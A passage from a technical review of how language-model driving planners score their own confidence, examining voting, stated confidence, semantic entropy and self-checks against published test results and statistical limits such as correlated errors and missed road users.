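The student's reported accuracy of 88.40% is the share of about 2,000 test frames in which its most probable action matched the teacher's. It doesn't measure how often the teacher is right, because the teacher's answer counts as correct by definition. If DeepSeek-V3 recommends accelerating towards a pedestrian in most of its ten answers, a student that does the same is marked correct, and a student that brakes is marked wrong. The result does show that a model small enough to run in a car can reproduce the teacher's vote well.

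LUNA-AD comes closer to an independent check. Yao and colleagues gave the voting system camera images from 300 frames of DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of recorded street scenes, and compared its choices with what the human driver did. A single answer at zero temperature matched the driver in 59.67% of frames, while ten graded votes at a temperature of 0.7 matched in 65.00%. Voting also beat the single answer at the other four temperatures tested, between 0.3 and 1.1, matching in 63.00% to 64.67% of frames. The driver's action was among the system's top three in 78.33% of frames.

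The comparison tests the system's choice of action, not the probability it assigned. The researchers had the leading action's probability and the driver's action for every frame, so they could also have measured calibration. In both printed scenes where the leading action had a probability of 0.802, the human driver took the action with 0.198. In one scene, at night, the system gave the higher probability to turning right, as the navigation instructed, but the driver went straight on. In the other, on a university campus, it gave the higher probability to continuing slowly ahead, but the driver steered right around an emerging car. Examples chosen for a paper can't establish an error rate, but these show why calibration figures for all 300 frames would have been useful.

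Yao and colleagues describe most of the mismatches as reasonable alternatives, and some surely are. On the campus, for example, driving straight on slowly may have been just as safe. But accepting alternatives makes the score harder to test. The system will rarely be marked wrong if any plausible action is acceptable, yet accepting only the driver's action would often mark it wrong for no good reason. To address this, independent judges could mark every acceptable action in each frame before seeing the system's answer.

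Another campus example shows a side effect of the 0.1 cut-off. The system gave a probability of 0.901 to a slow left turn and 0.099 to stopping, and Yao and colleagues present stopping as a safety-oriented fallback. This test involved no driving, but in the full system the planner would discard stopping before it generated a path, so the fallback would not be available. With ten votes, a single dissenting answer always ends up near the cut-off, and a slightly below-average grade is enough to remove it.

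LUNA-AD also learns from its failures. A monitor checks for collisions and unexplained standstills. When it finds one, DeepSeek-R1 reviews the decision and writes a corrected explanation, which the student can later retrieve when it meets a similar scene. The corrected examples have no action probabilities, so the researchers don't use them to retrain the part of the student that predicts confidence. A failure can therefore influence later scores only through the text in the prompt. With this addition, the system succeeded in four more of the 1,066 runs, by the same criterion.

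### The probability of the plan's wording

The token probabilities that a language model computes as it writes can also serve as a confidence score, with no further question. Bhatt, Siva and colleagues (2025), in *UNCAP*, use this for vehicles that warn each other about traffic in short text messages. If $p(\pi\mid o)$ is the probability of plan $\pi$ given the observations $o$, its uncertainty is the negative log-likelihood

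$$u=-\log p(\pi\mid o)$$

A plan with a probability of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01, and one with 0.43 has an uncertainty of 0.84.

A confidence score calculated by multiplying token probabilities depends on the wording as well as the decision. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a three-token plan scores 0.86 and a ten-token plan scores 0.60, even if they describe the same manoeuvre. Two phrasings of one decision can also split the probability between them. Yao and colleagues mention both problems in the CALMM-Drive paper. UNCAP partly avoids them by allowing only a few fixed replies, such as "merge" and "no merge".

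A model can assign a high probability to an answer without any information about traffic. In one published example, the prompt instructs the model not to merge if it receives no descriptions of other cars. The input contains none, and the model answers "no merge" with a probability of 0.993. The answer follows the instruction correctly, but its probability reflects how clearly the prompt determined it. If the instruction had been to merge when no cars were listed, the model might have given "merge" an equally high probability.

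UNCAP uses the score mainly to decide whether another vehicle's message is worth including. It compares the plan's probability with and without the message:

$$I=\log\frac{p(\pi\mid \text{own view and message})}{p(\pi\mid \text{own view})}$$

The vehicle uses the message if $I$ is positive, meaning that the message increases confidence in the plan, and otherwise leaves it out.

The rule's result depends on which plan $\pi$ stands for. For example, a car may intend to merge with a probability of 0.8 until another vehicle reports a fast car hidden from view, which lowers the probability to 0.2. If $\pi$ is the original plan, $I=\log(0.2/0.8)\approx -1.39$, and the rule discards a message that could prevent a crash. If $\pi$ is the new plan, not to merge, its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, so $I\approx +1.39$ and the rule accepts the message. But the rule would accept a false report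 of a hidden car just as readily, because a false report can be just as persuasive and raise confidence in the new plan by the same amount.

Experiments by Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the vehicle acts on warnings. In four simulated scenarios with merging traffic, junctions and hidden vehicles, messages raised the Driving Score, which combines progress, rule-following and comfort. But the planner's confidence and driving quality did not rise together.

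| Communication | Average confidence in the plan | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 48.9% |
| Messages from all vehicles | 0.44 | 78.8% |
| Images as well as text | 0.48 | 69.5% |
| Text from selected vehicles only | 0.78 | 80.3% |

Between the first two rows, driving improves greatly while confidence hardly changes. Between the second row and the last, confidence nearly doubles, but the Driving Score rises by only 1.5 points. The reported 61% fall in decision uncertainty is the drop in one minus the confidence, from 0.57 in the first row to 0.22 in the last. This figure describes the model's output probabilities and does not mean that planning errors fell by 61%.

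Results with different models suggest the same thing. Messages raised the confidence of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 by almost the same amount, 0.42 and 0.40 on the log scale, but their Driving Scores were 64.7% and 80.3%. Bhatt and colleagues could not calculate the gain for GPT-5 because its interface does not give users the token probabilities. C-TRAIL's vote counting needs only the text of the answers, so it would still work with GPT-5.

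UNCAP treats a second kind of confidence more carefully. For each object a vehicle detects, such as a car or a pedestrian, the detector gives a confidence that the label is right. Bhatt and colleagues adjust these figures with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit the error rate. They write that the same method could calibrate the plan score, which would require plans already marked right or wrong. When two vehicles detect the same object, UNCAP keeps the higher confidence. This seems risky even if each vehicle's figures are well calibrated, because choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to favour overestimates.

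### Competing descriptions of the scene

CALMM-Drive and the voting systems produce new confidences for each decision, while DriveMind carries confidence forward from one moment to the next. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single frame often has several plausible explanations. A slowing car may be giving way, preparing to turn, or reacting to something out of sight, and later frames can show which is right.

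DriveMind keeps four written hypotheses about the scene, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. About twice a second, a small vision-language model rewrites each hypothesis in the light of the new frame. The same model then rates from 1 to 10 how well the frame supports it, and the software rescales the rating $s_k$ to lie between 0 and 1. The new weight is

$$w_k^{\text{new}}\propto w_k^{\text{old}}\,e^{s_k/\beta}$$

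where $\beta$ controls how strongly the ratings affect the weights. This adapts the particle filter, a standard method for tracking something that sensors can't observe directly.

Small differences in rating build up quickly. Suppose two hypotheses about a cyclist, "about to cross" and "waiting", start with equal weights. If the model rates them 0.8 and 0.6 in every frame and $\beta$ is 0.5 (an invented value), the first has a weight of 0.60 after one update, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. Ten updates take about five seconds.

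The accumulation is useful when each frame brings new information, but frames half a second apart are often nearly identical, and the formula counts each one as new evidence. If the model misreads a stationary cyclist the same way every time, the wrong hypothesis also reaches 0.98. Repetition alone raises the score, as it does when a model gives five identical wrong answers to one prompt.

To avoid settling too early, DriveMind redraws its set of hypotheses in proportion to their weights when those weights become too concentrated. If two descriptions are then nearly the same, the model rewrites the one with the lower weight as a different plausible explanation. This can bring back an alternative that had almost disappeared. However, the same model rates the new hypothesis, so a consistent misreading would lower its weight again.

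The weights set how much each hypothesis contributes to the plan, rather than switching the language model's influence on or off. The software turns each of the four hypotheses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then feeds the weighted average of the lists to a path generator, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.78 contributes 78 per cent of the average. Shi and colleagues expect this to produce smoother behaviour when no explanation dominates. Averaging could also blend two incompatible explanations into one that fits neither, although the generator is trained on such averages.

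### Do DriveMind's weights identify the right manoeuvre?

Shi and colleagues tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. The full system had a Driving Score of 81.37, compared with 68.50 for a version that uses one interpretation of the current frame. The official success rate was also higher, at 54.09% compared with 41.36%. Driving Scores improved most where other people's intentions matter, by 20.0 points at junctions without traffic lights and 20.5 in encounters with oncoming traffic. At junctions with traffic lights, however, the success rate fell from 12.0% to 4.0%.

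The comparison changes several things at once, because the simpler version has no alternatives, no memory of earlier interpretations and no weights. A version with two hypotheses scored 70.00, barely better than with one hypothesis, but it started with only "go straight" and "stop", while the four-hypothesis version also starts with "slow down" and "change lane". Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison changes the available manoeuvres as well as the number of hypotheses. Much of the 12.87-point gain could come from the longer list of manoeuvres. The full system also scored lower on the benchmark's efficiency measure, 114.83 against 134.75, so some of the improvement may come from driving more cautiously.

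A separate test of the weights provides the best evidence about a score in any of these systems. Shi and colleagues kept the hypotheses fixed and changed only how the software weighted them. They compared the most probable manoeuvre with the one the simulator's expert autopilot had performed. The two matched in 93.0% of frames when the model's ratings set the weights, 77.9% with equal weights and 64.4% with random weights. The ratings therefore help identify which hypothesis leads to the expert's choice.

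One reason may be that DriveMind trains its model to give ratings. Human annotators and the language model Claude scored example hypotheses, and the vision-language model learned to reproduce those scores. Its training also rewards weighted predictions that match the expert's manoeuvre. CALMM-Drive and the voting teacher use general-purpose models that were not trained to judge driving decisions.

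The 93.0% result doesn't show that the weights are calibrated, and Shi and colleagues say the weights represent relative support "rather than calibrated probabilities". Like the graded votes, the weights must add up to 1, so the best of four wrong explanations can still get a weight close to 1. It is also unclear how widely the method works, because Shi and colleagues got unstable results when they added it to other driving models, including SimLingo.

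### The systems side by side

| System | Source of the score | How the planner uses it | Did the tests compare the score with correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRAIL | Agreement among five answers, combined with a motion check | Filters relations and scales the language model's influence on the search | Partly: relation accuracy before and after filtering, without coverage or calibration |
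| CALMM-Drive | Confidence that the model states for each of three decisions | Multiplies the score of each path | No: driving results with and without the confidence term |
| Voting system of 2026 | Ten votes weighted by stated confidence, which a small model learns to predict | Drops actions below 0.1 and multiplies the score of each path | No: the student's top choice against the teacher's |
| LUNA-AD | The same, with corrected examples after failures | The same | Partly: top choice against a human driver's on 300 frames, not broken down by score |
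| UNCAP | Probability of the plan's wording | Selects which messages from other vehicles to use | No for plans; labelled data calibrate the scores for detected objects |
| DriveMind | Ratings of four scene descriptions, accumulated over time | Weights the descriptions that guide the path generator | Partly: 93.0% manoeuvre accuracy against 77.9% with equal weights, without calibration |

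## When does agreement among repeated answers indicate that they are correct?

Agreement is good evidence of correctness when a model's mistakes vary between repetitions, but not when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Disagreement does not indicate an error when several answers are acceptable. Research on question answering has found many repeated mistakes, and they do not seem to become rarer in larger models. In tests on traffic images, checking for agreement either missed most of the wrong descriptions or rejected nearly all the correct ones.

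### Why agreement should work

C-TRAIL's list has eight labels for a vehicle's position, only one of which is right in each case. Independent mistakes should therefore spread over several labels, while correct answers all fall on the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives this as the reason voting works, and adds that correlated errors can give a wrong answer a majority.

How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how the mistakes arise. Suppose a model gives the right label 70 per cent of the time, and the software asks it to label each vehicle five times.

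| How the mistakes arise | Vehicles with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer can go wrong independently, with all seven wrong labels equally likely | 17% | over 99.9% |
| Each answer can go wrong independently, but always with the same wrong label | 17% | 98.6% |
| The model is always right about 70% of vehicles and always gives the same wrong label for each of the others | 100% | 70% |

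When each repeated answer has an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, agreement is a good sign of correctness even if the wrong answers all give the same label. Agreement is useless when the model consistently misjudges particular vehicles, because asking again only repeats the mistake.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *LLMs as a Jury* describes this by giving each problem its own chance $p$ of a right answer, drawn from a Beta distribution (a family of curves between 0 and 1). If average accuracy is $a$ and the correlation between errors is $\rho$, the chance that five answers are all wrong is

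$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^5\right]=\prod_{j=0}^{4}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

With an accuracy of 0.8 and an invented correlation of 0.5, all five answers would be wrong 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.03 per cent if they were independent. The five wrong answers might still name different labels, but there would be no correct answer among them to prevent agreement on a wrong label.

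Whether a model answers correctly can depend very strongly on the question, so its repeated answers tend to be right or wrong together. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) put 2,000 questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, ten times each. All ten answers were right for 48.2% of the questions and all ten were wrong for 36.5%. The model's accuracy on a separate test set was 57.2%. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, all ten would be right for only about 0.4% of questions.

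### From voting to semantic entropy

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in 2022. Their method samples several chains of reasoning for one question and takes the most common final answer. It uses agreement mainly to choose an answer, not to decide whether to trust it.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) uses repeated answers to look for false statements in longer text. The software generates several responses to the same prompt and splits one of them into sentences. In one variant, a language model then checks whether each of the other responses supports each sentence. A sentence with little support counts as a probable hallucination, meaning a claim that the model has made up. The method relies on the idea, summarised in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), that a model is more consistent about things it has learned.

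Answers that mean the same thing can seem to disagree when they are worded differently. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in *Nature* in 2024 with semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings instead of phrases. In the method described in *HalluScan* (2026), a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The software then computes the entropy of each group's share of the answers, much as C-TRAIL does with its labels. *HalluScan* divides this entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers to give a result between 0 and 1. Three answers of "just ahead on the right" and two of "front-right" would form one group with an entropy of 0. Three answers of "right-ahead" and two of "ahead" would form two groups and give 0.67/1.61, or 0.42.

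*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that majority voting needs answers that match exactly. Systems that describe traffic in free text therefore need to group equivalent answers before they can count votes.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary, changeable answers. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the method, explicitly treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem. A planner that gives more weight to every low-entropy answer ignores this distinction.

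### Agreement and stated confidence in newer models

Agreement is still some evidence of correctness in recent models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared the two across 36 combinations of model and question set and found that accuracy tended to rise with agreement, but it warns that agreement is "not a correctness probability".

CALMM-Drive prompts the model for a confidence figure instead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the two methods using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems. It measured stated confidence by averaging ten self-ratings from the model.

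| Measure on the same 50 questions | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with correctness (higher is better) | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers a filter keeps against the share of answers it keeps. Agreement looks better by one measure and stated confidence by the other, but with only 50 questions, neither difference is reliable. Combining several scores gave the best calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.13, but the paper concludes that none of them is good enough to be the sole basis for withholding an answer.

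Stated confidence can also fail completely. On 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the software could extract a usable confidence figure for only three, and those figures averaged 0.92 with little variation. Gemma 3 4B gave its maximum confidence for 97.7% of answers, and the AUROC was 0.55, close to chance. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers from the same model, but this appears to use the number of *correct* answers. Counting correct answers requires an answer key, so this result does not support any score that a vehicle could compute.

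Agreement among answers and the model's stated confidence can complement each other. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested each one, and a combination of the two, on models that write out long reasoning before answering. Average AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, depending on the measure used, the subject and the number of samples.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the calibration of a related method, which takes the most common answer and averages the confidence the model stated each time it gave that answer. The expected calibration error was 0.18 on question sets like those used in training and 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training reduced these to 0.10 and 0.18. Yao and colleagues' voting system for driving also combines votes with stated confidence, so a similar loss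 of calibration on unfamiliar roads is quite possible, though nobody appears to have measured it.

### Errors that repeat

When a filter keeps only judgements on which repeated answers are unanimous, its results depend heavily on whether the model's errors are scattered or systematic. Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgements, of which 800 are right, 100 are scattered errors and 100 are systematic errors. If the answers are unanimous for 90% of the right judgements, all the systematic errors and none of the scattered ones, the filter keeps 720 right judgements and 100 wrong ones.

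| Kind of judgement | Total | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Scattered error | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Systematic error | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

Of the 820 judgements kept, 720 are right, or 88%, compared with 80% before filtering. Querying the model more times doesn't remove the remaining errors, because it repeats the same wrong answers. Even a filter that removed every scattered error and kept every right judgement would leave 800 right and 100 wrong, or 89% right.

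The same limit appears in the statistics of voting. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that, when votes have a correlation of $\gamma$, $n$ of them vary as little as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. At 0.5, five votes are worth 1.7, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

Tests on real models show how completely an agreement score can miss systematic errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated one answer to each question at zero temperature and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, and measured how well several scores separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors.

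| Score | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability that the model gives to its own answer being true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy is the better score when errors vary between repeated answers, but the worse one when the same error repeats. Its poor result on repeated errors follows almost directly from the definition, because these errors have perfect agreement, which a right answer can match but not exceed. In the invented case, 90% of right answers are unanimous and tie with every systematic error, while the other 10% rank below those errors. This gives an AUROC of 0.45.

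A filter that only distinguishes unanimous answers from the rest has an AUROC of 0.95 for the scattered errors in that case, but 0.70 over all 200 errors. A published AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test as well as on the score, and may not hold for a driving model that makes a different mix of errors.

The mix of scattered and systematic errors seems to change as models grow. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated. Suppose the invented model improves in this way, so that it still makes all 100 systematic errors but only 20 of the 100 scattered ones. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. The filter now keeps 792 right judgements and 100 wrong ones, an accuracy of 88.8%. Discarding the other 108 judgements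 raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the filter's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.53.

Five queries would let through more errors than the strict 16-answer definition suggests. If a model gives the same wrong label 90% of the time, five answers all repeat it in 59% of cases, but 16 do so in only 19%. C-TRAIL's higher temperature of 0.7 should reduce the errors let through, because it makes the answers vary more.

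A model can appear confident in a wrong answer while still giving the correct one a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point where they commit to an answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. With a probability of exactly 0.2, at least one of five draws would choose the correct concept 67% of the time. Comparing repeated answers may therefore expose these errors, but not those where the correct answer has almost no probability.

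The studies of factual questions don't show how often a model repeats the same error when judging driving scenes. C-TRAIL's highway averages may mean that most of its errors repeat, but the error injection most likely tested only labels that varied between answers.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Asking several models instead of one might help if their systematic errors differ. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

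Larger comparisons are less encouraging because different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 42% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13%. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

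The 9.6% and 60% figures measure different things, because Tan and colleagues included cases where the second model was right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, both models give the same wrong answer on 30% of the first model's errors. Free-form questions also allow many more wrong answers than a list of four options. C-TRAIL's eight relation labels resemble multiple choice, and a prompt that confuses left with right could push different models towards the same wrong label.

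When two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are more accurate overall, even if they come from different companies. In the smaller group of models, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of this, because two good models that choose the correct option would both be marked wrong for the same answer. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, since the same study also found more strongly correlated errors among accurate models in ratings of job applicants, where errors were measured against human judgements.

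Models that share errors can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting does not identify which one.

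Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge the output of other models, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones worked best among the combinations it tested. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the test allowed for correlation.

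*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models on four tasks, shows that when votes are correlated, the error rate can stay above zero however many voters are added.

*LLMs as a Jury* finds that repeated answers from one model can be better calibrated than answers from a mixed panel whose members are equally accurate, even though the panel chooses the right answer more often. The choice of queries for a driving system may therefore depend on whether the goal is a more accurate judgement or a better calibrated trust score.

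### When disagreement is harmless

Disagreement between two safe actions, such as "slower" and "idle" behind a distant car, can greatly lower a trust score. If a model recommends "slower" 60% of the time and "idle" 40% of the time, five answers will all agree in only 8.8% of such scenes. A filter that requires unanimity would discard the other 91%, although none of the recommendations is wrong. C-TRAIL's commonsense trust formula would give these actions an average score of 0.54.

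The votes would get the same score even if a pedestrian had stepped into the road, making "idle" dangerous. C-TRAIL largely avoids this problem because it measures agreement on relation labels. Meta-actions depend on the driver's values as well as the scene, so several can be reasonable even when the model has understood everything correctly.

Semantic entropy solves a simpler version of this problem by grouping phrases with the same meaning. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* gives the example of "St" and "Saint", two openings that can lead to the same answer but raise the entropy if the software counts them separately. A planner could similarly group "slower" and "idle" when both are safe. But this requires first determining which actions are safe in the present scene, which is a large part of what the language model was meant to judge.

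A planner can avoid some of the harm by treating conflicting answers as options. In the voting system by Yao and colleagues, when votes split 60–40 between two actions, the planner generates two paths and compares them. The split affects which path the planner prefers, but the planner does not penalize both actions for the disagreement.

### Repeated checks on traffic images

The most direct driving evidence comes from *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024), which adapted SelfCheckGPT to camera images. The study used 920 images from Waymo's public dataset and 920 from PREPER CITY, a set of recordings from Gothenburg. GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA each described every image five times in short sentences such as "There are cars." GPT-4o or Llama3 then checked whether the other four descriptions supported each sentence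 in the first. The software flagged a description if average support was below 50%.

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested single sentences instead. It used 500 Waymo images with three descriptions each, and every model checked its own descriptions. People marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. The same group's latest test, reported in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026), used 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. LLaVA listed the visible road users and traffic lights five times, and GPT-4o checked the first list against the other four.

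The table shows the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each check discarded. The last column gives the AUROC of the keep-or-discard decision, calculated from those two shares. For the 2024 test, "wrong" means that a description included a road user who wasn't there.

| Test | Answers from | Checked by | Wrong answers discarded | Right answers discarded | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
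| 2024, whole descriptions | LLaVA | Llama3 | 0% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 2024, whole descriptions | GPT-4o | Llama3 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.50 |
| 2024, whole descriptions | LLaVA | GPT-4o | 29.9% | 19.9% | 0.55 |
| 2024, whole descriptions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.51 |
| 2025, single sentences | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 40.9% | 8.6% | 0.66 |
| 2025, single sentences | LLaVA | LLaVA | 25.1% | 11.2% | 0.57 |
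| 2026, lists of objects | LLaVA | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 91.7% | 0.53 |

An effective filter would discard most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones, and none of these comes close. The 2024 paper concludes that the method can filter out hallucinations but misses some. With every pair of models, it missed at least 70% of the wrong descriptions. The paper also reports better performance by day, but when GPT-4o checked LLaVA, it caught 26% of the wrong daytime descriptions and 39% of those at dawn, dusk or night.

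Precision, the share of kept answers that are right, can be high despite these failures. Llama3 discarded none of LLaVA's wrong descriptions, but 86% of the descriptions it kept were right because most were right to begin with. The paper reports that 76% of LLaVA's descriptions were right before checking. Discarding only right descriptions couldn't have raised that share to 86%, so the two figures probably cover different sets of descriptions.

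GPT-4o's check on its own sentences, the best result in the table, also looks less useful given that only 0.4% of those sentences were wrong. Out of 10,000 sentences, the check would remove about 16 of the 40 wrong ones and about 850 right ones, raising accuracy among the rest from 99.6% to 99.7%. For LLaVA, the published rates imply a rise from about 87% to 89%. Both are improvements, as the paper says, but a driving system might lose more from the missing correct sentences than it gains from removing the wrong ones.

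The 2026 test, by contrast, kept only 62 of the 1,000 lists. Of these, 57 (92%) were right, compared with 69% before the check. The format of the answers may explain why so few lists passed. The prompt asked LLaVA to repeat an object's name once for each one it saw, so a list with three cars does not fully match a list with four, whereas "There are cars" would be consistent with both. An agreement threshold of 50% can therefore be very lenient for one kind of answer and very strict for another.

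The 69% is hard to interpret because Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists matched the human labels perfectly. The check must have used a looser definition of a right answer, which they do not explain. Running the experiment twice gave almost the same counts, so the check is repeatable, but it could still make the same mistakes each time.

### Road users that no answer mentions

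For a vehicle, failing to mention a pedestrian is usually worse than inventing one, and repeated answers are especially poor at revealing omissions. SelfCheckGPT tests only the sentences that a response contains, so if five descriptions of a scene all leave out the same pedestrian, the descriptions agree and there is no sentence about the pedestrian to test.

Omissions were common in all these tests. In the 2024 experiment, about a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions left out a type of road user that was in the image. When GPT-4o checked the descriptions, it flagged 5.9% of the incomplete ones and 6.2% of the complete ones, so its flags were unrelated to the omissions. Llama3 flagged fewer than 1% of the incomplete ones.

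Mahawatta Dona and colleagues then deleted poorly supported sentences and checked the shortened descriptions again. GPT-4o now flagged 14.9% of its own incomplete descriptions and 38.3% of LLaVA's. Some of this improvement may come from errors that the filter introduced. Deleting a correct sentence about a pedestrian creates a new omission, and a description that loses most of its sentences becomes both incomplete and easy to flag.

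In the object lists from 2026, both models overlooked far more objects than they invented. Across 1,000 images, GPT-4o overlooked 2,123 objects and invented 154. GPT-4.5-preview, a later model, overlooked 1,591 and invented 252. A check that catches only invented objects would miss most of either model's errors.

Voting makes the result worse when the wrong answer is the more common one. If a model misses a pedestrian in 80% of its answers, independently each time, a majority of three misses the pedestrian in about 90% of cases. *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4V and LLaVA find pedestrians. It found that best-of-three voting did not effectively help models that often missed them, but that adding information from earlier video frames improved detection.

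C-TRAIL is less prone to omissions because its perception software supplies the list of vehicles and the language model only has to label them. The image tests therefore don't predict how well agreement works in C-TRAIL. They more closely resemble the task in systems that use a language model to view the road directly, such as CALMM-Drive and LUNA-AD. For those systems, the tests give little reason to assume that a consistent description is complete.

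## How many queries and how many labelled cases does a usable score need?

Five queries are enough to rank judgements roughly, but it takes 59 identical answers to establish that a model gives the same answer more than 95% of the time. Repeating the query cannot show how often that answer is right, so measuring accuracy requires labelled cases, meaning judgements that somebody has checked against the truth. Estimating an accuracy of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled cases for each kind of vote split. More queries also take more time, and C-TRAIL, which uses five, already takes longer per decision than its planning cycle allows.

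### What identical answers establish

Suppose a model gives a certain label with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance that $M$ answers all give that label is $p^M$. At 95% confidence, a unanimous vote rules out only those values of $p$ that would produce it less than 5% of the time. The boundary is

$$p^M=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.05^{1/M}$$

| Identical answers | The model gives this answer more than | Chance of this result if the true share is 80% |
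|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% of the time | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% |
| 20 | 86% | 1% |
| 59 | 95% | almost none |

If five queries all return the same label, its commonsense trust is 1.00. But over hundreds of queries, the same model might give that label 55% of the time and a rival label 45%, which would score 0.34. $p$ measures only how often the model gives the answer. When the model makes a systematic error, $p$ is close to 1, so extra queries only confirm that it keeps making the mistake.

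Scores from five votes also vary a lot by chance. If a model labels a car "right-ahead" 80% of the time and "ahead" 20%, five votes are unanimous in 33% of cases, split 4–1 in 42% and split 3–2 in 26%. These outcomes score 1.00, 0.65 and 0.40 respectively, although the model's label probabilities are the same each time.

### Why a few votes understate the entropy

C-TRAIL puts the observed vote shares directly into the entropy formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate, and on average it is too low. An answer the model gives one time in ten is missing from 59% of sets of five votes, and a missing answer enters the formula with probability zero. Chance also makes many samples more lopsided than the true shares. In the 80–20 example, the true entropy is 0.50, but the average over sets of five votes is 0.38. Trust therefore averages 0.70 instead of the 0.65 that the true shares would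 give.

The Miller–Madow correction, from 1955, adds an estimate of the shortfall:

$$H_{\text{MM}}=H+\frac{K-1}{2M}$$

where $K$ is the number of different answers that appeared. A 3–1–1 split has three, so its entropy rises from 0.95 to $0.95+2/10=1.15$ and its trust falls from 0.31 to 0.25. A unanimous vote has $K=1$ and gets no correction at all, which is awkward, because those are the votes that the planner relies on most. The formula is also only a first approximation. *Orthographic depth at two scales, with English also matched for lexicon size* (2026), a linguistics paper that applies it to spelling and pronunciation, makes no claim that it bounds the error.

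Another approach is the Chao–Shen estimator from ecology, which uses the number of answers that appeared exactly once to estimate the total probability of unseen answers. With five votes, it gives an entropy of 0.79 for a 4–1 split and 0.71 for a 3–2 split. This reverses the plug-in order because the estimator treats a lone vote as a sign that other rare answers exist. It also gives a unanimous vote an entropy of zero.

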